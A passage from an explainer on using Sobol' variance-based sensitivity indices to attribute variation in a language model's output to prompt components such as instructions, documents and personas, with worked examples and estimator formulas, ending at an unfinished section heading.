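# Sobol' indices for attributing a language model's output variation to parts of its prompt

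## Background: dividing the variation in a model's output among parts of its prompt

Sobol' indices divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs and the combinations of those inputs. They are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol', and scientists use them to find which uncertain parameters most affect a computer simulation's results. The same calculation works on a large language model, a program that continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Researchers must first divide the prompt into parts that can vary and choose one number to measure in the response.

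The parts that vary are the *prompt components*: an instruction, a persona ("You are an experienced nurse"), an example, a retrieved document. Each component has two or more *levels*, the alternative texts that can stand in its place, and one of the levels may be no text at all. The *output score* is a single number computed from the model's response, for instance the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. With $X_1, \dots, X_k$ for the levels of $k$ components and $Y$ for the score,

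$$Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_k),$$

where $f$ covers everything in between: assembling the prompt, running the model, scoring what comes out. Nobody needs to know what $f$ looks like inside. It's enough to be able to run it.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, built a prompt from components around the sum "3+2=". One component was an instruction with eight levels: seven texts, ranging from "Pretend you're a math expert" to a lone underscore, and the empty string. The other ten were worked sums, five right and five wrong, each either present or absent. That makes $8 \times 2^{10} = 8{,}192$ prompts. They ran all of them through two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. A design that runs every combination once is called a *full grid*. Their score was the probability of the token "5" after the prompt,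 divided by its probability after the bare sum. The score varies a good deal across the 8,192 prompts, and Sobol' indices measure how much of that variation comes from the instruction, how much from the false example "2+2=3", and how much from particular combinations of the two.

Much of the work on attributing a model's output to its prompt explains only one response to one prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as scoring each unit of a given context for its contribution to a response the model has already generated to a question. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which deletes random sets of sentences from a single prompt, runs the model on the shortened versions, and fits a linear model, giving the most weight to the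 versions closest to the original. The fitted coefficients are importance scores for the sentences of that prompt, and they may be quite different for another prompt.

Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, made the same distinction for mathematical models in general. Local sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes around one chosen input, while the global approach studies the function over its whole domain. Whether an analysis is global depends on the range of inputs the analyst samples, not on the formulas. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), for example, applies Sobol′ indices to the regions of a single image by masking them at random, so the results explain only that image's classification. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026)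 is more global than the deletion methods because it varies both the prompt template and the question. It splits the variance in the model's next-token logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) between them, and the template accounts for more of it in all the models tested except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

So a variance share always depends on the *input distribution*, the probabilities with which the analyst draws the levels of the components. In the rest of this section, each component's level is drawn independently of the others.

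### An example with three components

Suppose that a prompt contains a question and up to three further pieces of text: an instruction to answer from the supplied document ($a$), the document itself ($b$), and a persona line ($c$). Each is present or absent with equal probability, as if the analyst tossed a coin for each. Code presence as +1 and absence as −1, and let the output score, the probability of the correct answer, be

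$$f = 0.5 + 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.05c + 0.10ab.$$

No real language model comes with such a formula, but this one lets readers check every index by hand against the eight scores.

| Instruction ($a$) | Document ($b$) | Persona ($c$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.95 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.85 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.35 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.55 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.45 |
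| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.35 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |

Adding the persona raises the score by 0.10 whatever else is in the prompt. This is twice the persona's coefficient, because going from absent to present is a step from −1 to +1. Adding the document raises the score by 0.60 if the instruction is present and by 0.20 if it isn't. Adding the instruction raises the score by 0.40 if the document is present and does not change it otherwise, which is roughly what one would expect of an instruction to answer from the document.

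Someone who started from the bare question and tried each of the three components on its own would therefore measure gains of 0, 0.20 and 0.10, and would discard the instruction. Changing one thing at a time has the general weakness that it doesn't detect interactions. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer global methods.

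### Variance, conditional expectation and the first-order index

The *expectation* of the score, $E[Y]$, is its average over the input distribution. In the example it is the plain average of the eight scores, 0.5. The *variance*, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, is the average squared difference from the expectation. The eight differences are 0.45, 0.35, −0.15, −0.25, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.5, so the variance is 0.5/8 = 0.0625.

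A *conditional expectation*, $E[Y \mid X_i]$, is the average score with component $i$ held at one level while all the others go on varying. It has one value for each level. With the document present the average score is $(0.95 + 0.85 + 0.55 + 0.45)/4 = 0.70$, and with the document absent it is 0.30. These two averages have a variance of their own. Each lies 0.20 from the mean and each occurs half the time, so the variance is $0.20^2 = 0.04$. Dividing by the variance of the score gives the document's *first-order index*:

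$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_b = \frac{0.04}{0.0625} = 0.64.$$

The averages for the instruction are 0.60 and 0.40, which gives $S_a = 0.01/0.0625 = 0.16$. Those for the persona are 0.55 and 0.45, which gives $S_c = 0.0025/0.0625 = 0.04$. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) compares such indices to the R² of a regression. $S_i$ is the proportion of variance that one could explain by knowing only component $i$ of the prompt.

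The three indices add up to 0.84. The remaining 0.16 belongs to no single component.

### The functional ANOVA

To say where the remainder sits, one has to split the function before splitting its variance. The *functional ANOVA* (for "analysis of variance") writes any $f$ with finite variance as a mean, plus an effect for each component, plus an effect for each pair, and so on up to all $k$ at once:

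$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots k}(X_1, \dots, X_k).$$

The terms are averages with the lower-order terms taken out:

$$f_0 = E[Y], \qquad f_i = E[Y \mid X_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - f_0 - f_i - f_j.$$

Terms with more components follow the same pattern. Any term with two or more components is called an *interaction*, and it measures the part of their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. With $k$ components there are $2^k$ terms in all, so three components give eight. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) writes out the three-component case in full for language models.

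Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, get from this split of the function to a split of the variance in a few lines. Square both sides, subtract $f_0^2$, and take expectations. On the left this leaves $E[Y^2] - E[Y]^2$, which is the variance. On the right it leaves the variance of every term, plus a crowd of products of two different terms. Every one of the products averages to zero, because each term of the ANOVA averages to zero over any of its own components while the others stand still. What survives is

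$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Var}(f_{ij}) + \dots + \mathrm{Var}(f_{12\dots k}).$$

In the example one can watch this happen. The formula for $f$ is already its own functional ANOVA, with $f_a = 0.10a$, $f_b = 0.20b$, $f_c = 0.05c$, $f_{ab} = 0.10ab$ and nothing in the other three places. The product of $f_a$ and $f_b$ is $0.02ab$, and since $a$ and $b$ have the same sign half the time and opposite signs the other half, it averages to zero. The square of +1 or −1 is 1, so the variance of each term is just its coefficient squared:

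$$0.0100 + 0.0400 + 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0625.$$

The last 0.0100 is the interaction between instruction and document, and its share is $0.0100/0.0625 = 0.16$, the missing part.

The cancellation requires the parts of the prompt to vary independently. If the analyst included the instruction mostly in prompts that also had the document, $ab$ would no longer average to zero and the shares would not add up to the whole. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls this a major limitation of measures built on the functional ANOVA. The section "Components that do not vary independently" discusses it further.

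Some prompt studies use the word "interaction" for a different quantity. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) has three factors (output format, persona and urgency) with three levels each, so a full grid has 27 conditions. Its interaction is the score under the full combination minus a prediction, which is the baseline score plus the change that each factor produces in isolation. In our example, with the bare question as the baseline, the prediction is $0.25 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55$ and the actual score with everything present is 0.95, so the interaction is 0.40. The functional ANOVA interaction term at the same point is 0.10. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures a departure from the baseline prompt and the second measures a departure from the average over all prompts. Only terms of the second kind have variances that add up to the variance of the score.

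The choice of reference point also changes the measured effects of single components. The instruction has no effect when added to the bare question, but its first-order index, which averages over the other components, is 0.16.

### The total index

The interaction of 0.16 belongs to the instruction and the document jointly, and a first-order index leaves it out for both. The *total index* puts it back:

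$$ST_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the components except $i$. We hold these fixed, vary component $i$, and take the variance of the output. We then average this variance over every setting of the other components.

When the document is present, adding or removing the instruction changes the score by 0.40 (between 0.55 and 0.95 or between 0.45 and 0.85, depending on the persona), so the variance is $0.20^2 = 0.04$. When the document is absent, the instruction doesn't change the score, and the variance is zero. The average variance is 0.02, so $ST_a = 0.02/0.0625 = 0.32$. For the document, the variance is 0.09 with the instruction and 0.01 without it. The average is 0.05, so $ST_b = 0.05/0.0625 = 0.80$. For the persona, the variance is 0.0025 in every setting, so $ST_c = 0.0025/0.0625 = 0.04$, the same as its first-order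 index.

| Component | Average score, present | Average score, absent | $S_i$ | $ST_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ($a$) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Document ($b$) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Persona ($c$) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | | 0.84 | 1.16 |

Under independence the total index of a component equals its first-order index plus the shares of all the interactions that involve it. The reason is an identity that holds for any split of the inputs:

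$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_{\sim i}]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})].$$

The first piece on the right is the variance that the other components can explain together, which is the sum of all the ANOVA terms without $i$. The second piece is therefore the sum of all the terms with $i$. For three components, *Sensitivity Analysis in Practice* (Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues, 2004) gives $ST_1 = S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$. In the example, $ST_a = 0.16 + 0.16$.

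All the shares, interactions included, are non-negative and add up to 1. The first-order indices are only some of these shares, so their sum can't exceed 1. The total indices cover every share at least once, so their sum can't be less than 1. It usually exceeds 1, because an interaction between two components is counted in the total index of both, and one among three components is counted three times. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) makes the same point about these repeated interaction terms. Both sums equal 1 only if there are no interactions. In the table, the single interaction of 0.16 is left out of the sum of the first-order indices, which is 0.84, and counted twice in the sum of the total indices, which is 1.16.

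Why stop at these two sets of numbers, when the functional ANOVA supplies a share for every combination? Mostly because of the count. With $k$ components there are $2^k - 1$ shares. The eleven components in the arithmetic prompt of Lauziere and colleagues would have 2,047 of them, against 22 first-order and total indices. Saltelli and colleagues recommend computing the $S_i$ and $ST_i$ for this reason, as a fairly good description at a reasonable cost. A gap between the two indices of a component reveals that it takes part in interactions. It does not reveal with which partners. (In the example the partner is easy to guess, since only two components have a gap.)

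### Where the indices come from

*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) traces the analysis of variance (ANOVA) to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, who divided the variance of a quantity among sets of factors on a finite grid. The extension of ANOVA from grids to functions goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. Hoeffding studied the variance of what he called U-statistics, which average a function over all the ways of picking a few observations from a sample. Sobol' arrived at the decomposition in 1969 through work on numerical integration.

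Each prompt component has a finite list of levels, so prompt components are more like the factors in Fisher's factorial designs than the continuous parameters Sobol' had in mind. The definitions still apply, because the decomposition works whenever the inputs vary independently, whether they are continuous, such as a temperature, or discrete, such as a choice among five personas.

The indices date from a paper that Sobol' published in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. In 2001, Sobol' called the definitions "more or less evident" and considered the paper's breakthrough to be its algorithm, which estimates the indices from values of the function at randomly chosen points. The algorithm is important for language models because they provide only such values, not a formula. Computing the values can take a lot of processing, so analysts sometimes fit a *surrogate*, a model of the scores that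 needs less computation, and analyse that instead of the language model (see "Estimating the indices through a surrogate").

*Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) introduced the total index in its present form. This "total effect" index, built within Sobol's scheme, includes all the interactions between one parameter and the rest.

### Two questions, and a missing sign

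The two indices answer different practical questions, and it is worth keeping them apart because people tend to call both of them "importance".

First-order indices help in choosing which input to fix. Saltelli and colleagues call this factors prioritisation and frame it as a bet on which single input, once fixed, would give the greatest expected reduction in the output's variance. The best choice is the input with the largest $S_i$. In the example, that is the document, and fixing it removes 64% of the variance on average.

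The 64% is an average over the document's levels, which can differ a lot. If the document is always present, the possible scores are 0.95, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.45, with a variance of 0.0425. If it is always absent, they are 0.35 and 0.25, with a variance of 0.0025. Fixing the instruction as absent lowers the variance to 0.0125, but fixing it as present raises the variance from the original 0.0625 to 0.0925, because every prompt now has the instruction that makes the document matter so much. Saltelli and colleagues point out that fixing an input can increase the variance. They average over the levels for another reason, which is that in their setting nobody knows an input's true value beforehand. Someone who already knows which text will stay in the prompt should compute the variance at that level instead of relying on $S_i$.

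Total indices are used to decide which components to ignore. Component $i$ has no influence if and only if $ST_i = 0$, and in that case one can fix it at any of its levels without changing any score. (A first-order index of zero does not guarantee this, as the section "What strong interactions do to the indices" explains.) In practice an index is small rather than zero, and Sobol′ gives a bound on the error from treating it as zero. If the component is fixed at a randomly drawn level, the average squared error in the scores, as a fraction of their variance, is never less than $ST_i$, and it is below $3\,ST_i$ with a probability of more than one half.

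In the example, the persona has $ST_c = 0.04$. If the analyst writes it into every prompt, the resulting scores are right for the half of the original prompts that already had it and 0.10 too high for the other half. The mean squared error is 0.005, which is 8% of the variance, or twice the total index. Whether 8% is negligible depends on what the scores are for. The index covers only the levels in the analysis, so an untested persona could still have a drastic effect on the scores.

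Neither index shows whether a component raises or lowers the score. Both are built from squares, so an increase and a decrease of the same size give the same value. If $+0.20b$ in the formula were changed to $-0.20b$, the document would lower the average score from 0.70 to 0.30 instead of raising it from 0.30 to 0.70, but every index would stay the same.

This happens in the regressions of Lauziere and colleagues. In Mistral-7B, the correct example "1+1=2" raised the score by 0.033 on average, and the equally correct "0+1=1" lowered it by 0.033. Each appeared in half of the prompts, so each contributes $(0.033/2)^2$ to the variance, and their first-order indices are equal. Variance shares can hide differences between models in the same way. Relative to no instruction, "Pretend you're a math expert" had a coefficient of +0.045 in Mistral-7B and −3.057 in GPT-OSS-20B. From the variance share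 of the instruction component, a reader could learn at most that instructions matter more in GPT-OSS-20B.

Reporting the conditional averages $E[Y \mid X_i]$ next to the indices shows how the output changes with each component, not just how much of the variance the component explains. Francom and Nachtsheim do this in their study of a model of material strength, where one input alone explains about 70% of the variance in the output. A plot of that input's average effect shows that raising it lowers the predicted stress. In a full grid, the averages require no extra computation because they are already used to calculate $S_i$. They give the sign of the effect for a component with two levels, but an instruction with eight levels has eight averages and no single direction, since some may lie above the mean and some below.

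## Choosing the components, their probabilities and the output score

The worked example calculated every index from eight scores. Before collecting such scores, the analyst has to decide how to divide the prompt into components, what probability to give each level of a component and how to turn the response into a number. Later calculations can't undo these choices, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of the components.

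### Where to cut the prompt

Published studies divide prompts into parts of almost every size. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, treat each word of a multiple-choice question and its options as a component. They prefer words to tokens because models split words differently. For example, Llama-2-7B divides "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* varies parts defined by their function, such as the persona.

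Dividing a prompt into smaller components takes more computation, because twenty words, each present or absent, give more than a million possible prompts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues limit the computation by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only a few of them further. The 88 machine-learning practitioners in their survey showed no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and the finer ones.

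How the prompt is divided also determines what counts as an interaction. Suppose the analyst treats the instruction and the document of the worked example as one component with four levels (both, only the instruction, only the document, neither). That component has a first-order index of 0.96, which includes the interaction between the two texts. So a finding that the parts of a prompt hardly interact is always specific to one way of dividing it. A sensible rule is to match the components to the decisions somebody has to make. For example, a developer deciding whether to include a document has little use for indices of its individual words.

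Some components belong in the design even though nobody wants to choose between their levels. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) tests two features of the role given to a model, and also varies prompt length and persona precision because both could affect quality and cost and be confounded with the effects of interest.

The results may depend on whatever the analyst holds fixed. Qin and colleagues measured the effects of word combinations under one prompt template and again under a slightly different one, for example with "Answers" changed to "ANSWERS". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the strongest effects reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. These effects are measured relative to a fully masked question and are not functional ANOVA terms, but their instability is a good reason not to carry indices over from one template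 to another.

### What "absent" means

The analyst must also define what it means for a component to be absent. Lauziere and colleagues replace the component with the empty string. Qin and colleagues replace missing words with a mask, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use either a mask or text from a language model. Deletion shortens the prompt and can leave an instruction referring to a missing document. A mask fills the gap but adds a symbol that few users would type. Replacement text reads naturally, but its own content may affect the output.

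Even a filler chosen to carry no meaning can affect the score. In the arithmetic experiment, the single underscore lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 0.231 compared with no instruction, a statistically significant change. It lowered Mistral-7B's score by 0.020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The choice of what "absent" means matters most for weak components. In GPT-OSS-20B, "To do addition, add the two numbers" raised the score by 0.130 compared with the empty string, and so by 0.361 compared with the underscore. If the instruction is present in half of the prompts, it contributes $(0.130/2)^2 \approx 0.004$ to the variance when "absent" means the empty string and $(0.361/2)^2 \approx 0.033$ when it means the underscore, which is nearly eight times as much. In Mistral-7B, switching from the empty string to the underscore increases the contribution by about a quarter.

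### The input distribution

Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, describe the usual situation in engineering, where the input distributions express the practitioner's belief about poorly known parameters. A prompt has no such parameters, because whoever wrote it knows whether it includes, for example, a persona line. The analyst therefore has to choose the input probabilities, and this choice can affect the indices more than any property of the model.

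Suppose the document in the worked example is present in 90% of the prompts instead of half, and everything else stays the same, including all eight scores.

| Share of variance | Document in 50% of prompts | Document in 90% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Document | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Persona | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Instruction × document | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The instruction and the document have changed places, for two reasons. If the presence of a component changes the average score by $d$ and its probability is $p$, its first-order term has variance $d^2 p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The document still raises the average score by 0.40, but at $p = 0.9$ its contribution falls from 0.04 to 0.0144. Meanwhile the instruction, which does nothing without the document, now has it in most prompts. Its average effect goes up from 0.20 to 0.36. (The section "What strong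 interactions do to the indices" follows this up for components that work only in combination.)

Both columns are correct. The right-hand one suits someone who runs a service whose search finds a document for nine questions out of ten, and who wants to know why its answers vary in quality. A researcher comparing what the two texts can do has no reason to use the nine-in-ten figure.

Using a full grid with equal weights is also a choice of probabilities. In the arithmetic experiment, the instruction is absent from only one prompt in eight because there were seven texts to try. Adding or removing a text would change that proportion (see "Components with unordered alternatives").

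A component's share of the variance depends on the range of its levels as well as their probabilities. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) divides the variance of a model's answers among what the user wants to know, how the user words it, and the model's own uncertainty. One of its prompts is a question about how long a delivery route in San Francisco will take, with a variable number of stops. If the number of stops ran from 2 to 40, it would probably account for most of the variance. If it ran from 10 to 12, the share due to wording would be larger, even though the model was no more sensitive to wording than before. The range of wordings also affects the shares. Kunievsky and Evans reword each prompt by translating it through two randomly chosen languages and back into English, and a rougher method of paraphrasing would probably give wording a larger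 share.

### Turning a response into a number

The choice of score depends on how much access one has to the model. Lauziere and colleagues point out that a closed model returns only text, which limits the score to measures such as correctness or a grader's rating, while an open model also provides token probabilities. Their own score is a ratio of probabilities whose denominator is the same for every prompt. The denominator therefore cancels out of every index, and the indices are the same as for the numerator alone.

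For a longer text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues take a response that the model has already written and average the log probabilities of its tokens under the altered prompt. This score measures how well the altered prompt supports that particular response, so a prompt that leads to an equally good but differently worded answer can get a low score.

*Correctness* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is easy to understand, but Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object that it doesn't distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer to every version of the prompt. The variance of correctness is zero in both cases. They also note that the likelihood of a response can change considerably between prompts even when its text stays the same.

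The variation attributed to the prompt can depend heavily on how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the likelihoods of the answer options. The alternative gives the response and the correct answer to another language model, which judges whether they match. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with the conventional method and 0.005 with the judge, so the variance was about 3,000 times larger with the conventional method.

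Sobol' indices would not reveal this difference, because they add up to 1 however large or small the total variance is. A template could have an index of 0.9 under both scores but matter in practice under only one. The total variance should therefore appear next to the indices.

An average over many questions can also hide changes that cancel out. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each of several benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on the harder GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Computing indices for each question separately will reveal prompt effects that barely show in the overall accuracy.

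A *grader's rating* works for open-ended text, but the grader has its own sensitivities, as *JudgeSense* (2026) stresses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions is a small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing a response with a known answer. Hua and colleagues found that changing the judge in the easier task, comparison with a known answer, made little difference for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.020 when it judged itself. The grader and its prompt should at least stay the same throughout an analysis. Any remaining randomness in the ratings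 adds to the sampling noise, which is covered in the section "Estimating the indices by running the model".

The analyst can also combine several scores into one. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* scores each response by the quality of its proof minus one point per 1,000 tokens. With such a score, a persona that only makes responses longer may have a large index.

*Embeddings* can be used to compare texts when there is no right answer. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) used this measure to test whether adding a role such as "doctor" or "comedian" to a medical question shifts the responses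 by more than their ordinary variation. The sizes and p-values of the shifts depended on the embedding model, although the effects of the more creative roles were consistent. Scores that count shared words or phrases (BLEU and ROUGE) reacted strongly to small changes and were less reliable. Rauba and colleagues also warn that finding no shift means only that the similarity scores did not shift.

The same caution applies to every score. Kunievsky and Evans give "three" and "3" the same value because the difference is irrelevant to their question. A persona that changes the tone of every response but none of the answers has a total index of zero when the score is correctness, and perhaps the largest total index when the score is embedding similarity. Similarity to a reference text also doesn't measure the direction in which a response differs, so two responses can be equally far from the reference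 and have nothing in common with each other.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared how several scores affect the ranking of input passages. The rankings from two of the text-based scores had a correlation of 0.75 for summaries and 0.83 for question answering, while those from the log-probability score clearly differed from the others. In their automated tests, explanations based on log probability performed best when evaluated with other scores, but the practitioners found explanations based on BERTScore, an embedding-based similarity, more faithful.

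### Interaction depends on the scale

Even two scores that contain exactly the same information can give different indices. The *log-odds* of an answer with probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is zero at $p = 0.5$ and has no upper or lower limit. Suppose that two components, coded as in the worked example and each present in half of the prompts, act on the log-odds as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 3 + 2a + 2b.$$

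There is no $ab$ term, so there is no interaction. The table converts the log-odds to three other scores. Correctness here is 1 if the right answer has a probability above one half.

| | Log-odds | Probability | Log probability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 7 | 0.999 | −0.001 | 1 |
| Only one present | 3 | 0.953 | −0.049 | 1 |
| Neither present | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 | 0 |
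| First-order index, each | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The interaction on the probability scale comes from *saturation*. Adding one component to a prompt with neither raises the probability by 0.68. Adding the other then raises it by only 0.05, because the probability is already close to 1. Each addition raises the log-odds by 4.

The amount of saturation depends on the question as well as the components. For a harder question with the same components, the constant in the formula could be 0 instead of 3. The probabilities would then be 0.982, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.018, the two steps would be equal, and the interaction would be zero on the probability scale as well.

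Using log-odds as the output score can create interactions instead of removing them. In the worked example of the previous section, the persona added exactly 0.10 to the probability in every prompt. On the log-odds scale, its effect ranges from 0.40 (when the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55) to 1.21 (when it rises from 0.85 to 0.95), so it now interacts with the other components.

Some evidence suggests that language models combine parts of a prompt roughly additively in log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the examples in a prompt as evidence that accumulates on a logarithmic scale, while the probability of the answer follows an S-shaped curve. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) tested prompts with ten components of two levels each and used the log-odds between two answers as the score. In Qwen2.5-7B,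 the components on their own accounted for 87.3% of the variance, and adding the interactions between pairs brought this to 96.8%. These figures don't apply to probabilities, where saturation could make the interactions much larger.

Probability suits questions about how often users get the right answer, while log-odds suit questions about how strongly a component shifts the model's output, whatever the model's starting point. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the probability that a model assigns to the true outcome as evidence accumulates. Because this depends on the model's starting probability, the paper also reports the total change in log-odds, which begins at zero for every model.

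Log-odds magnify small changes in probability near 0 and 1. The step from 0.999 to 0.999999 is about as large in log-odds as the step from 0.03 to 0.97, so changes that few users would notice can dominate the variance. Sometimes, though, such changes are important. Going from 0.953 to 0.999 adds less than 0.05 to the probability but makes errors about fifty times rarer. Another problem arises when the analyst estimates the probability from repeated responses, because ten right answers out of ten give infinite log-odds.

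### Scores with several coordinates

An analyst who doesn't want to reduce an embedding to one similarity can keep all its coordinates. For an output $Y = (Y_1, \dots, Y_m)$, Gamboa and colleagues add up the variances before dividing:

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{l} \mathrm{Var}(E[Y_l \mid X_i])}{\sum_{l} \mathrm{Var}(Y_l)}.$$

The index does not use the covariances between coordinates. Its denominator is the average squared distance of a response from the mean response, so no reference text is necessary. Rotating the coordinate system does not change the index, which is useful for embeddings because their individual coordinates usually have no meaning. Gamboa and colleagues prove that this is the only index with that property in the family they consider.

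The formula can also address the objection that *POSIX* raises to using correctness as the score. Each option of a multiple-choice question gets its own coordinate, equal to 1 if the model chooses it and 0 otherwise. The variance is then zero if the model always chooses the same wrong option and positive if it switches between two wrong options.

Coordinates with more variance have more weight in the index. Suppose a component explains 3 of the 4 units of variance in one coordinate and none of the single unit in another. Its index is $(3 + 0)/(4 + 1) = 0.6$. *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013) derives an alternative that first standardises the output by its covariance matrix. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, this gives the average of 0.75 and 0, which is 0.375. Standardising makes sense for a few quantities in different units, such as accuracy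 and length. For an embedding, it gives equal weight to the directions in which the responses differ most and those in which they hardly differ. If there are at least as many coordinates as prompts, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the alternative index can't be computed.

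## Estimating the indices by running the model

With three on/off components, the analyst can compute every index exactly from eight runs. With thirty, there are more than a billion possible prompts, so the analyst has to estimate the indices from a sample. The usual method estimates a component's total index from pairs of prompts that differ only in that component. Applying the definition directly would require many runs at every sampled setting of the other components.

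### Two samples and their hybrids

The analyst draws $N$ prompts from the input distribution and writes their levels in a table $A$, with one row per prompt and one column per component. A second, independent draw fills a table $B$ of the same size. For each component $i$ there is also a hybrid table $A_B^{(i)}$, a copy of $A$ that takes column $i$ from $B$. Here is one row of each table for the worked example:

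| Table | Instruction | Document | Persona | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | present | present | absent | 0.85 |
| $B$ | absent | present | present | 0.55 |
| $A$ with instruction from $B$ | absent | present | absent | 0.45 |
| $A$ with document from $B$ | present | present | absent | 0.85 |
| $A$ with persona from $B$ | present | present | present | 0.95 |

The Jansen estimator of the total index is half the mean squared difference between $A$ and the hybrid, divided by the variance $\hat V$ of the scores in $A$:

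$$\widehat{ST}_i = \frac{1}{\hat V}\cdot\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f(A_j) - f(A_{B,j}^{(i)})\right)^2.$$

Row $j$ of $A$ and row $j$ of the hybrid differ only in component $i$, which is drawn independently for each. Given the other components, their outputs are two independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the variance. Half the squared difference therefore estimates $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})$ at that setting of the other components, and the average over the rows estimates the numerator of $ST_i$.

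The same hybrids also give the first-order index. Row $j$ of $B$ and row $j$ of the hybrid have *only* component $i$ in common, so half their squared difference estimates the variance that remains when component $i$ is fixed. Subtracting it from the whole leaves the variance that component $i$ explains alone:

$$\widehat{S}_i = \frac{1}{\hat V}\left[\hat V - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f(B_j) - f(A_{B,j}^{(i)})\right)^2\right].$$

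Tables $A$ and $B$ take $N$ runs each, and each of the $k$ hybrids takes another $N$, for $N(k+2)$ runs in all. Many papers write this as $N(p+2)$, with $p$ for the number of inputs. In *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, Yu and Joseph (2026) run only $A$ and the hybrids, because the total indices don't use the scores of $B$. This reduces the number of runs to $N(k+1)$.

If an on/off component's two levels are equally likely, about half of its hybrid rows are identical to the rows of $A$ they came from, as the document's hybrid row was above. Yu and Joseph describe designs that choose $B$ to make each replacement as large as possible. The equivalent for an on/off component is to flip it in every row, which makes every pair informative. The divisor then becomes 4 instead of 2, because two equally likely scores that differ by $d$ have a variance of $d^2/4$.

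### How precise the estimates are

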